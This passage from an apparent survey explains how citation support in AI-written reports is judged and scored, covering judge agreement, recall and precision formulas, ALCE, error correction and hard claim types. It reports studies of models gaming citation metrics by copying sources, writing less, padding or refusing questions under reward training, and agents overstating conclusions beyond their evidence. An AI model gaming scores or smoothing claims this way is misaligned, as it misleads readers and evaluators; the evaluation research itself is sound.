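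*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* compared eight recent language models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, and found no statistically significant difference in how well they judged factual support. This suggests a cheap model may be good enough. However, a council of six language models produced the test's labels, so a mistake that most models make could easily have been labeled as the right answer.

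### Why reported agreement varies

Some studies report far higher agreement than TREC's 56%. In the medical study by Zhang and colleagues, two annotators checked 70 verdicts by a model judge, using three labels, and agreed with it 91% and 89% of the time. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with the majority vote of three annotators on five classification tasks related to citations, and reported Cohen's kappa values from 0.79 to 0.88. The studies used different models, but the differences between their tasks probably explain more of the higher agreement.

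One difference is how much the judge has to read. In the medical study, the answering model had already picked out a quotation, so the judge and the annotators only had to compare a claim with a short extract. At TREC, each passage was typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, and people still missed statements. A judge reading a full web page or research paper has many more chances to miss something, but may also find support that a short extract leaves out.

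High agreement between a model and human judges on extracts shows that the model can compare two short texts, but not that it can find the right sentence in a 40-page report. The comparison is also unfair if the person and the model see different material, as in *AttributionBench*. A person who has read the whole page may accept a claim because of a paragraph the model never received.

Neither models nor people are consistently the more lenient judges. At TREC, the models were more lenient than people in judging support. In the medical study, the model was stricter than the annotators whenever they disagreed. Each judge therefore has to be tested for excessive strictness or leniency on the kind of text it will be used for.

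Agreement can also rise because raters see the model's answer first. When people at TREC edited GPT-4o's labels, they agreed with it 16 percentage points more often than when they worked from scratch. Some of this is probably anchoring, in which an initial answer pulls later judgements towards it, but the two conditions covered different topics, so it is unclear how much. People still chose no support where GPT-4o chose full support in 6.3% of cases when editing, compared with 5.9% from scratch. The extra agreement therefore seems to come mainly from borderline cases, where a rater has less reason to insist on a different label.

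Asking people to approve a verdict can produce even higher figures. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators saw a model's scores for deep research reports together with its reasoning, and marked 97.5% of the scores as reasonable rather than unreasonable. These scores were for report quality, not citation support, but in both cases a rater may find a verdict reasonable even if they would not have reached it independently.

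The same concern applies to Seo and colleagues, whose annotators read a model's argument against the existing label and then decided whether the argument was correct. This finds mistakes efficiently, but a persuasive argument may have led annotators to reject some labels they would otherwise have chosen. In a cleaner test, people would judge a random sample using the same evidence the model had, without seeing its verdicts.

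### Is support from the cited passage enough?

Xu and colleagues object to judging a citation only by whether the cited passage entails the claim. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a passage that supports its claim about inertia but seems to come from the script of a science-fiction film, even though the system had also retrieved a physics textbook. An entailment test gives this citation full credit because it doesn't compare the passage with the other retrieved sources.

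The test can also be too harsh. A citation that supports half of a statement may fail completely, even if the system found nothing better and the citation would still help a reader. Other statements don't come from the retrieved documents, such as those that repeat the user's question or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences in the answer. *CiteEval* doesn't require a citation for these.

In the alternative, the judge first decides whether each statement comes from the retrieved documents, the user's question, earlier parts of the answer or the model's own knowledge. For statements based on the documents, the judge then proposes changes to the citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding one that supplies missing evidence. Finally, the judge uses these changes to rate the original citations from 1 to 5. Three annotators did this for each of 1,200 answers. Their agreement (Krippendorff's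 alpha) was 0.98 on where statements came from and 0.77 on the ratings.

The researchers then tested how well automatic measures matched these human ratings. AutoAIS uses a T5 entailment model to test whether the cited passages support a statement, and LQAC uses GPT-4o to do the same. CiteEval-Auto applies the new procedure using GPT-4o. The table shows each measure's correlation with human ratings of individual statements, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

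| Measure | All statements that need citations | Only statements with citations |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS recall | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| LQAC recall | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| CiteEval-Auto | 0.73 | 0.47 |

CiteEval-Auto does best in both columns, but this doesn't show that entailment is the wrong test. The human raters followed *CiteEval*'s guidelines, which reward credible sources and penalise redundant ones, so a measure built on the same guidelines has an advantage. About three fifths of the improvement over AutoAIS in the first column appears with LQAC, which suggests that much of it comes from using a stronger model. All three correlations are much lower for statements that have citations, so part of the measures' agreement with the raters apparently comes from just detecting missing citations.

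The simpler test also doesn't require comparing a citation with everything the system retrieved. An outside checker often can't make that comparison because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, many commercial systems show users only the sources they cite. The simpler test also keeps support separate from source quality. If the film script gets a 3, by contrast, a reader can't tell whether it failed to support the claim or was just a poor choice of source.

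Whether a cited source supports a claim doesn't depend on whether a better source exists. *CiteEval* partly accepts this. In one of its examples, a sentence compares two network devices, a hub and a switch, but the best available source supports only the half about the hub. The researchers argue that this sentence should never get the top rating, because a reader still can't verify all of it.

The wider search is most useful after a claim fails the simpler test. For the Halden closure, a judge who searched the other sources would find the evidence in Source 2, and the writer could then keep the claim and change the citation.

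## Turning verdicts into scores

Evaluators usually reduce a judge's verdicts on a report, often hundreds, to two percentages, citation recall and citation precision. The Halden passage has only four sentences and five claims, yet its recall can range from 25% to 100%, depending on how evaluators split it, pair it with sources and choose what to count.

### Recall, precision and F1

Liu and colleagues defined both scores for their study of search engines. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that their citations fully support. If a statement has several citations, the judge considers them together. As they point out, an answer could get high recall by citing every page on the internet after every sentence. Citation precision discourages this, because it is the share of citations that help to support the statement they are attached to:

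citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

Here N is the total number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statement on their own. T_ps is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Suppose a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one source for each benefit. Both sources count towards T_ps, so putting the two benefits in one sentence doesn't lower the score.

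F1 combines the two scores as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. An answer with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, although the ordinary average is 55%. Recall and precision are now standard for long reports. Eight of the 12 benchmarks for research answers that Hwang and colleagues compare in detail use both.

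### Scoring the Halden passage

The simplest method scores whole sentences and applies each marker only to its own sentence. The first and last sentences of the passage have no marker, so they fail. The second cites Source 1, which gives the traffic figure but not the closure, so it fails too. Only the sentence about the cost of the repairs has full support, from Sources 1 and 2 together, so recall is 1/4.

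The passage has three citations, so N = 3. The citation in the second sentence gives partial support, but it doesn't count because the sentence isn't fully supported. The two citations for the cost do count because together they fully support the claim. So T_fs = 0, T_ps = 2, and precision is (0 + 2)/3 = 2/3. F1 is 4/11, or about 36%.

Scoring by claim gives higher recall, and how much higher depends on the pairing rule:

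| Claim | Same-sentence markers | Markers also cover earlier uncited sentences | All sources | All sources, opinion excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4,000 vehicles a day by 1960 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed for repairs in 1962 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repairs cost twice as much as the bridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most important crossing | No | No | No | Not counted |
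| **Recall** | **2/5** | **3/5** | **4/5** | **4/4** |

The passage and its sources are the same in every column. The passage scores 100% in the last column, even though the citation for the closure is wrong and no source mentions the bridge's importance. The second column seems to me the fairest standard for readers. They could reasonably take the first marker to cover the opening year, but they would have no reason to look for the closure in Source 2.

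Two methods can also give the same score for different reasons. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) counts a statement as supported if at least one source in the answer supports it. The Halden passage would again get 3/5, but the closure claim would now pass, and the cost comparison would fail because no single source gives both prices.

Excluding statements can affect scores just as much in real evaluations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the AI-written summaries that Google shows for medical searches. A model judged 5,735 of 12,175 statements with citations to be supported, or 47.1%. That calculation excluded another 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 33.4%.

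### ALCE and automatic scoring

Liu and colleagues paid people to make these judgements. In the same year, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that computes both scores automatically. It uses the T5 entailment model from *TRUE* to make the judgements.

ALCE treats each sentence as a statement s_i with a set of cited passages C_i. The function φ(premise, hypothesis) is the model's verdict, which is 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. A statement's recall is 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(concat(C_i), s_i) = 1, where concat joins the passages into one text. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.

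This judge can't recognise partial support, so ALCE needs a different rule for precision. It treats c_ij, the jth citation of statement i, as irrelevant if both of these hold:

(a) φ(c_ij, s_i) = 0

(b) φ(concat(C_i \ {c_ij}), s_i) = 1

The symbol "\" means "without". A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it. A citation's precision is 1 if its statement has full support and the citation isn't irrelevant. The Halden passage also gets 2/3 under this rule. Neither source supports the cost comparison alone, so the comparison needs both, and both citations count.

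The rule deliberately allows some redundancy. If two passages each fully support a statement, both count, because people often cite extra sources for important claims such as medical advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) uses "citation precision" for a stricter measure that counts only citations whose removal would leave the statement unsupported, so two passages that each fully support a statement both score 0.

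To test ALCE, Gao's team asked people to judge answers from three systems. ALCE's verdicts matched theirs 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The average scores often agreed more closely. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, people's judgments gave ChatGPT a recall of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% from ALCE. ALCE wrongly rejected nearly as many statements as it wrongly accepted, so these errors largely cancelled out. It was less reliable at spotting irrelevant citations, and people accepted about a third of those it flagged.

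The scores matched human judgments less well when a system used the same judge to select its answers. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and the system kept the one with the highest ALCE recall score. On ASQA, this raised recall by 8.6 points when measured with ALCE but by only 4.6 when measured by people. Nearly half of the apparent gain came from selecting answers whose ALCE scores were too high.

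In the main 2023 results, ChatGPT had a recall of 73.6% on ASQA and 51.1% on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from Reddit. GPT-4 scored 68.5% and 44.0% with the same number of passages. Those models are out of date, but the formulas are still in use. *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes reports with text and images, applies them to claims instead of sentences. Newer judges don't necessarily agree with people more often, at least on research reports. Hwang and colleagues had experts and a model judge the same claims. The model agreed with the experts 69% of the time on recall and 75% on precision, and was usually more lenient.

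### When a useful citation counts as redundant

Adding a good source can lower a sentence's precision under ALCE's rule. Suppose the Halden cost sentence also cited a Source 3, which repeats that the bridge cost £40,000. Source 1 would then count as irrelevant, because it doesn't support the comparison on its own and Sources 2 and 3 together support it without Source 1. Source 3 would count as irrelevant for the same reason, so the sentence's precision would fall from 2/2 to 1/3. Liu and colleagues' formula would count all three citations because it includes partial support.

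In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) fix the problem without needing a judge that recognises partial support. They also accept a citation if adding it to some of the other citations turns insufficient evidence into full support. Source 3 passes because Source 2 is insufficient alone but sufficient with Source 3. On ELI5, GPT-3.5's precision for the same answers was 24.9% under ALCE's rule and 47.2% under theirs. They note that which rule is better depends on whether readers want concise or comprehensive citations.

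Qian and colleagues' change to recall is harder to defend. To avoid penalising common knowledge and transitions, they ignore any uncited sentence that no retrieved passage supports, but this also exempts invented claims that have no citation. In the Halden passage, their rule would still count the uncited first sentence as a failure, because Source 1 supports it. It would ignore the last sentence, which is the worst, because neither source supports it, and recall would rise from 1/4 to 1/3 as a result.

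*ALiiCE* (2024) raises a different objection to scoring whole sentences. Suppose a sentence makes two claims and cites one passage after each. The first passage supports both claims, while the second supports only the claim it follows. ALCE counts the second passage as redundant because the first supports the whole sentence and the second doesn't. But a reader checking the second claim would find support for it in the second passage.

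The remedy is to use the sentence's grammar to match each group of markers to its claim, then calculate recall and precision for each claim. The second passage then has to support only its own claim, so it counts toward precision. For GPT-3.5's ASQA answers with citations at several points in a sentence, precision was 74.2% by this method and 67.2% by ALCE's. Recall was 75.4% by this method and 80.4% by ALCE's, presumably because a passage cited for one claim could no longer help support another.

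The method depends on where the writer puts the markers, so it wouldn't split the second Halden sentence, whose only marker comes at the end. Models also rarely placed citations this precisely. In one setting, only 8% of GPT-3.5's ELI5 answers had citations placed this way. Most text still needs a separate step to extract claims.

### How to raise a score without better support

A system can easily get a high citation score by copying a source and citing it. Gao and colleagues tried this with two artificial systems. One returned the top retrieved passage as its answer and scored 99.4% for both recall and precision. The other returned only the first two sentences of that passage and scored 98.7%.

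They argue that ALCE catches such shortcuts because it also scores fluency and correctness. Fluency measures how closely the text resembles human answers, and correctness on ASQA is the share of known short answers that appear in it. The whole passage scored only 20.8 for fluency, compared with ChatGPT's 66.6. The two-sentence version read well enough but scored 18.9% for correctness, compared with ChatGPT's 40.4%. This defence works best for questions with known answers. A research report rarely has a list of correct answers, so evaluators have to write or generate a list of points it should cover.

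Real systems also copy from their sources. When Liu and colleagues asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations were accurate, but the response didn't address the question. Among the four search engines they studied, those with higher citation precision tended to be rated less useful.

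Training a model on such a score makes the problem worse. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, write the share of supported sentences as

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

where s_a is the share of the model's own sentences that have support, s_c is the same share for copied sentences, and ρ is the proportion of sentences that are copied. Copied sentences nearly always have support, so s_c is larger than s_a and R rises with ρ. If s_a is 80% and s_c is 98%, for example, increasing the proportion of copied sentences from 40% to 70% raises R from 87.2% to 92.6%, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

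They then trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to maximise R. They also tried adding a penalty for drifting from the original model and, separately, a penalty for copying. The table shows the results on ASQA. "Empty" sentences are those the checking model accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Supported (R) | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers |
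|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for R | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Support rose in every case, but the answers got worse. With only the reward for R, the model copied more and wrote very little. The penalty for copying led it to write empty sentences and refuse most questions. Pham and colleagues had more success by rewarding only supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that add something to the question. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of such self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the number with support rose by 46%. These scores measure support from the passages a model was given rather than from individual citations, but a citation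 score creates the same incentives.

A system can score better by writing less, because a short answer has fewer claims that can fail. Song and colleagues counter this with F1@K, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that have support. Recall is min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the median number of claims in the answers being compared. This recall measures how much an answer says, so it isn't the same as citation recall. If K is 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1@K is 0.4. An answer with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, gets 0.8.

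Rewarding the number of claims can encourage padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that, for every method that wrote long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained supported but irrelevant claims. One training reward rose with the number of such claims. Scoring relevance as well can help. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), judges preferred a model trained only for factual precision over the original model 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for relevance raised this to 54.4%, and factual precision was still 23.1 points above the original model's.

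A system can also cite only the sentences that are easy to support. If a report makes 50 claims and correctly cites sources for the ten simplest, its precision is 100%, because precision ignores sentences without citations. Its recall is 20% if all 50 claims count, but rises a lot if the judge exempts many of the uncited ones. Reporting the number of citations helps expose such choices. *DeepSurvey* (2026), a system that writes literature surveys, had a recall of 0.630 with 0.287 citations per sentence, while a competitor had 0.503 with 0.307. So citing more often can't explain DeepSurvey's higher recall.

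Some rewards give points for citations that don't support their claims. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a method for training deep research agents, 60% of the citation reward comes from F1 and 40% from whether the cited labels match documents the agent retrieved. An answer that cites only irrelevant documents would still get the 40% if the agent had retrieved them.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's mistakes can make a score misleading even if the system doesn't exploit them. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 80% of unsupported ones. If 90% of a report's claims are supported, the judge accepts 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% of all claims from the supported group and 0.20 × 10% = 2% from the unsupported group. The report scores 87.5%, which is slightly too low. A second report with only 60% of its claims supported scores 57% + 8% = 65%, which is too high. The scores differ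 by 22.5 points, although the true difference is 30.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true share of supported claims and p the share that the judge accepts. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge accepts a supported claim and q₀ the probability that it rejects an unsupported one. The accepted claims are the supported ones it gets right and the unsupported ones it gets wrong:

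p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, the denominator is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75. A score of 87.5% becomes (0.875 − 0.20)/0.75 = 90%, and a score of 65% becomes (0.65 − 0.20)/0.75 = 60%. The uncorrected score is right only when true support is 80%. Above that, wrongly rejected claims outnumber wrongly accepted ones, and below it the reverse is true.

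To use the formula, evaluators must estimate q₀ and q₁ by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of claims. Small errors in these estimates can noticeably change the result. If the judge in the example actually rejects only 70% of unsupported claims, a score of 65% corresponds to 54% true support, not 60%. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human-labelled examples, however many claims the model judges. The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct, and the disputed cases at TREC give some reason to doubt this.

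A weak judge makes the correction unstable. If q₀ + q₁ is 1.1, the denominator is 0.1, and an error of one point in the score becomes an error of ten points in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing one set of estimates for several systems assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. That assumption seems risky for citations, since the gap between human and model scores at TREC 2025 varied widely between systems.

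### An average or every claim?

Recall is an average, so it doesn't show how many texts are fully supported. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for answers to medical questions. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, but nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. A patient who reads only one answer may care more about the second figure.

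But this stricter measure is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes when a report is long. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, all of them supported. The judge from the earlier example would still reject about ten, so the report would fail.

Now suppose that five of the 200 claims lack support. The judge would reject about four of these and about ten of the supported ones, for a score of roughly 93%. The correction turns this into 97.5%, the true share of supported claims, but it doesn't identify the five unsupported ones. Rechecking all 14 rejected claims would find four of the five, and the fifth would be among the 186 that the judge accepted.

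## Why support is harder to guarantee in a long text than in a short answer

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, a long report is less likely than a short answer to have support for every claim, because it makes more claims. If a text makes n claims and each has support with probability p, the expected number of unsupported claims is n(1 − p). With 100 claims and p = 0.95, a report will have an average of five unsupported claims. This holds whether or not the errors are related, because expected values add.

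The chance that every claim has support does depend on how the errors are related. If they are independent, it is pⁿ:

| p | Expected unsupported claims in 100 | Chance that all 10 have support | All 100 | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 99% | 90% | 82% |

If errors are independent, a text with 100 claims has a 95% chance of being fully supported only when each claim has about a 99.95% chance of support, or roughly one unsupported claim in 2,000. Short answers can fail too. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found about 13 claims per summary and no support for 11.0% of them. Under the same assumption, only about 22% of summaries would be fully supported.

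### When errors cluster

Errors may not be independent. Suppose a system bases five claims on each source, and misreading the source leaves all five unsupported. A report with 100 claims has 20 such groups, and each fails with probability 0.05. The expected number of unsupported claims is still five, but the chance of full support is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, compared with 0.6% if errors were independent. Clustering makes fully supported reports more common but increases the average number of errors in the rest.

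The possible effect of clustered errors depends on p, the probability that each claim is supported. However the errors are related, the chance that all n claims are supported is at most p and at least 1 − n(1 − p). For 100 claims, that chance must be between 90% and 99.9% if p = 0.999, but it could be anywhere from 0% to 95% if p = 0.95.

When models write from memory, their errors seem to cluster only fairly weakly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies and checked each fact against Wikipedia and Google. The correlation between errors in neighbouring facts was only about 0.1, and it was close to zero for facts further apart. When they made the first sentence of each biography false and let the model continue, accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy across all the later sentences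 didn't fall at all.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested small open models without retrieval. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported, and this ratio increased with model size.

A correlation of 0.1 between consecutive claims makes little difference. If each claim depends only on the one before it, the chance that all 100 claims are supported rises from 0.6% to 1.0% at p = 0.95, and from 37% to 40% at p = 0.99. Errors in cited reports may cluster more strongly because many claims can rely on the same misread page. Agents can also carry early errors into later steps, as *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes.

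The value of p may also fall as a text gets longer. In the biographies, the share of accurate facts fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it can reliably reproduce. When they asked for 400 words on two topics instead of one, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Lengthening a preceding section on another topic had almost no effect. The decline in accuracy may not apply to cited reports, because a system that can search the web doesn't have to rely on facts learned in training.

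### Comparisons, totals and trends

Some claims are much harder to support than others. Suppose 90 of a report's 100 claims are simple facts, each with a 99.9% chance of being supported by its cited evidence. The other ten claims combine several sources, and each has an 80% chance. If errors are independent, there is a 91% chance that all 90 simple facts are supported, but only a 10% chance that all 100 claims are.

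Long reports contain many claims of the harder kind. Often no single passage states the claim, so the evidence has to come in several parts:

| Claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "Bridge repairs cost more in Norway than in Sweden" | A figure for each country, covering the same period and the same kind of repair |
| Total | "The county spent £300,000 on bridge repairs in the 1960s" | The cost of each repair, and evidence that none is missing |
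| Trend | "Traffic rose steadily during the 1950s" | Counts for several years, made in the same way |

Figures for 1950 and 1960 alone would support the claim that traffic was higher in 1960, but not that it rose steadily. For joint support, *CompareDR* sensibly instructs its judge not to fill in a missing premise and to preserve dates, conditions and denominators. If one source gives the Norwegian cost per bridge and another gives the Swedish cost per kilometre of road, the judge can't assume the two are comparable.

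The last sentence of the Halden passage calls the bridge the most important crossing in the region, which implies a comparison with every other crossing there. To support it, the writer would need a source that makes this comparison. Without one, the writer would have to define importance, perhaps as daily traffic, and then find a complete list of crossings and a recent figure for each.

Some claims also need a calculation and a definition. *FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,008 questions about pairs of companies and their quarterly financial reports. For each clause of an answer, a model has to cite the relevant paragraphs, write a short program for any calculation and identify the financial concepts it used. This lets a reader check where the numbers came from and what the model did with them. For example, the claim that Company A's profit margin fell by more than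 Company B's needs eight figures (profit and revenue for both companies in two periods), a definition of profit margin and a calculation.

GPT-4o cited 75.0% of the paragraphs that the experts had marked as evidence when it wrote the answer and its attributions together. But only 26.3% of its programs ran, and it identified 17.3% of the relevant concepts. Among the errors that Long and colleagues found in 150 of its outputs, 25% involved the cited evidence, 22% were programs that didn't run, 20% were mistakes in extracting numbers or calculating with them, and 15% involved outside knowledge that the model used without citing it.

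These models date from 2024, and current ones would almost certainly write better programs, but a correct citation can still be only part of the support for a calculated claim. The answers averaged 52 words, so the difficulty came from combining evidence rather than from length. A long report may contain dozens of such calculations.

### Right answers with incomplete citations

A model can combine its sources correctly and still cite too few of them. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) call this citation failure and distinguish it from response failure, where the answer itself is wrong. In their example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", the response has failed, and better citations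 wouldn't help because no combination of the documents supports that date. If the model gives the right date but doesn't cite the document that identifies the capital, the citation has failed because a reader can't fully verify the answer.

Most citation scores mix the two. To separate them, Buchmann and Gurevych used questions with known answers and known evidence, each with about 20 documents to choose from. They then measured the share of necessary documents a model cited, using only the questions it had answered correctly. On one set of questions, Qwen3-32B cited 62.5% of the necessary documents overall but 76.1% when its answer was right.

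One study tested 18 models on four sets of questions. In two sets, RepliQA and BoolQ-M, a single document is enough to answer each question. RepliQA answers appear word for word in the document, while BoolQ-M answers are "yes" or "no", so the model has to infer them. MuSiQue questions require a chain of two to four facts from different documents. NeoQA includes two-step chains and questions about the time between two events. The table shows the share of necessary documents that five of the models cited when they answered correctly.

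| Model | RepliQA (one document, stated) | BoolQ-M (one document, inferred) | MuSiQue (chain) | NeoQA (chain or time span) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.1% | 98.6% | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 98.8% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6% | 100% | 74.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

Having to infer the answer caused almost no trouble when one document was enough, but all five models did worse when they needed several. They usually cited the document that contained the answer but often left out those that supplied earlier steps in the reasoning. Most models cited too few documents on these questions, and some of the documents they cited were wrong.

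Even at GPT-5.2's 87.0% on MuSiQue, a reader can't fully check many of the answers, because the score is an average over documents. If every incomplete answer lacked one of two necessary documents, about a quarter of the answers would be incomplete. MuSiQue answers average only two or three words, so here too the problem is the number of sources a claim needs. The comparisons and totals in a long report also need more than one source.

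### "Most studies find"

A claim about a whole body of research needs evidence about how many studies there are as well as what they found. Suppose a report says that most studies find that cycling to work lowers blood pressure, and cites three studies that found this. The citations show that three studies found the effect, but not whether there are four studies in total or 40. A review that found the effect in 14 of 20 studies would support the claim, as long as the report limits it to the period and kinds of study that the review covered.

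Without such a review, the writer has to provide the count. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that a literature synthesis record its search criteria and which studies it included or excluded, and keep its own conclusions separate from what the studies reported. *ScholarStack* (2026), a system that organises material for scientific agents, stores the scope of each synthesis and marks every cited finding as supporting, opposing or limiting it. A checker could use such a record to test whether "most" is accurate, but couldn't do so with only a list of favourable citations.

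The evidence may also be too mixed to settle a claim. For claims of scientific consensus, *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) adds a third verdict, "uncertain", for when relevant evidence exists but doesn't resolve the claim. If nine studies found an effect and eight didn't, a judge who must choose between "support" and "refute" will give a misleadingly firm answer.

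### "No study has"

Claims that something doesn't exist are harder still to support, because a page that doesn't mention a thing rarely shows that the thing doesn't exist. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) explains when a missing mention does support a "no". The evidence must completely cover some collection, and that collection must include everything the question asks about.

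In one example, the question is whether any paper at a conference, in any of its tracks, had "calibrated retrieval" in the title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains that phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown, even if the titles are the same. The answer is also unknown if the list is a complete index of the main track only, because such a paper could be in another track.

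In a test of three fairly small models on 5,000 such questions, the models without special instructions gave a firm "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to between 12% and 28%. The hardest cases were those where only the type of source implied that a list was partial. No model recognised more than 28% of these under the four main sets of instructions. Larger models may do better, but a research agent can easily make this mistake because it usually sees a page of search results.

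*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that claimed earlier work on solving certain equations with neural networks had not tested one component separately. Reviewers found abstracts for four related papers, but these didn't show everything the papers had tested. Both the automated audit and the human reviewers marked the claim as unverifiable. Reading the full papers would have settled what those four had tested, but not whether anyone else had tested the component.

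A cited page cannot by itself establish that no study exists. If the page says that no study has tested something, the claim passes the "according to the source" test, at least as of the page's date. But its writer could have missed a study, or someone could have published one since. It is usually better to report the search: "A search of PubMed in March 2026 for trials of this drug in children returned none." The record of the search can fully support that sentence, and readers can judge how thorough the search was.

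### Introductions and conclusions

An introduction or conclusion may summarise dozens of sources in one sentence. That sentence is supported if the claims it summarises are supported and together justify it. Suppose the body of a report describes rising repair costs at three bridges, and the conclusion says that bridge repairs are becoming more expensive. The sources support a rise at those three bridges, but supporting the general claim would require figures for a representative sample of bridges.

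*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often reports contain this kind of leap. The paper calls a conclusion "smoothed" if it draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence allows. For each main conclusion, one agent searched all of the report's cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for limits and counterevidence. A model judge then compared the conclusion with everything they found and rated the smoothing from 1 (none) to 5.

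On questions about AI research, the share of conclusions that the judge rated 3 or higher ranged from 27% for GPT Sol 5.6 with web search to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator who rated some of the same claims agreed with only 62% of the judge's ratings of 3 or more. But the examples are convincing. One report said that three techniques together would let AI models grow very large without becoming slow. The sources showed that each technique can reduce computing costs in particular settings, but none had tested all three together. Checking the evidence for each technique separately wouldn't reveal that the claim about the combination was unsupported.

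Sentences that credit several sources at once are also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues describe a sentence that cited several forecasting studies as the motivation for two design features. The automated audit rejected it, partly because it counted an extension that the notes had left for future work as part of the claim. Human reviewers accepted it because they read it as crediting the features to the studies collectively, not both features to each study. Another sentence credited three methods, but the record contained a source passage for only one. For the other two, it had little more than a brief classification, some titles and an internal summary, so the reviewers marked the whole attribution as unverifiable. A writer can avoid both problems by stating what each source contributes.

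### Meaning across paragraphs

In a long text, a definition or limit in one paragraph can change the meaning of a claim many paragraphs later. Suppose a report limits its figures to bridges built before 1940, and ten pages later states that repair costs doubled. The evidence should show that costs doubled for those bridges. A source on all bridges isn't enough, even if it explicitly states that repair costs doubled. But an extractor given only a few neighbouring sentences will leave the limit out of the claim, and the judge will then accept the wrong source.

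A writer's choice of what to include can also create an impression that no sentence states, as order did in the example of the mayor and the auditors. If a report spends five paragraphs on the benefits of a new bridge and one sentence on its costs, readers will probably conclude that the benefits are greater. To check that impression, someone has to write it down as a claim, such as "The benefits of the bridge outweigh its costs", and compare it with all the relevant evidence the writer found, including what the report left out. Checkers who see only the finished report can't make the full comparison, and they may disagree about what the report implies.

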